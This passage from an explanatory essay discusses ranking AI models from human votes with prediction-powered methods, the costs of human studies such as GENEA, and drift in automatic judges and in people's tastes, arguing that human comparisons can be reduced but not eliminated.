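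Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, extend the method to whole rankings, including rankings where maintainers show some pairs more often than others. In their simulations, it cut the cost of an evaluation by up to 53 per cent. They cite Arena's mathematics ranking of October 2026 as a case where votes are scarce. The top model could have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th.

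GENEA would gain less, because halving the votes in its study of how well gestures fit speech would save only about £115 per model, and the maintainers would still have to prepare the clips and run the study. They would also need an automatic judge that agrees with people about that fit on most clips.

### When old votes go out of date

A predictor trained on old votes can go wrong when new systems have faults that the old ones didn't. For example, a program that learned to penalise jerky movement may fail to penalise gestures that are smooth but meaningless. A predictor can also go wrong when people's tastes change, as happened on Arena, where voters became harsher about unchanged models.

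*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) gives an example of the second problem. Researchers adjusted an AI evaluator to match one wave of human ratings of research ideas, then used it to select new ideas. People rated the new ideas 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones, but they also rated an unchanged control idea 0.44 points higher than before, so the apparent gain disappeared once the researchers corrected for this drift. They could detect the drift only by collecting a second round of human ratings.

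A common proposal is to keep the automatic judge and use repeated human studies to recalibrate it. In each round, people would judge a random sample of outputs from the new systems and some stored outputs from old ones. If people disagree with the unchanged judge about the old outputs more than they used to, their tastes have probably changed. If disagreement has grown only for the new outputs, the judge is probably scoring some feature of the new systems' outputs incorrectly. The maintainers would then retrain the judge on the latest votes.

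Recalibrating on old systems alone would be cheaper, but it would miss the second kind of error and might not fully correct the first. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* subtracted the drift shared by 18 unchanged models, and four of them still had a significant trend.

The reply is convincing, but it supports making human studies smaller, not replacing them. Sargent and colleagues prove that a better judge lets maintainers collect fewer randomly chosen human comparisons. But unless the judge is perfect, the ranking becomes unreliable if the share of these comparisons falls to zero.
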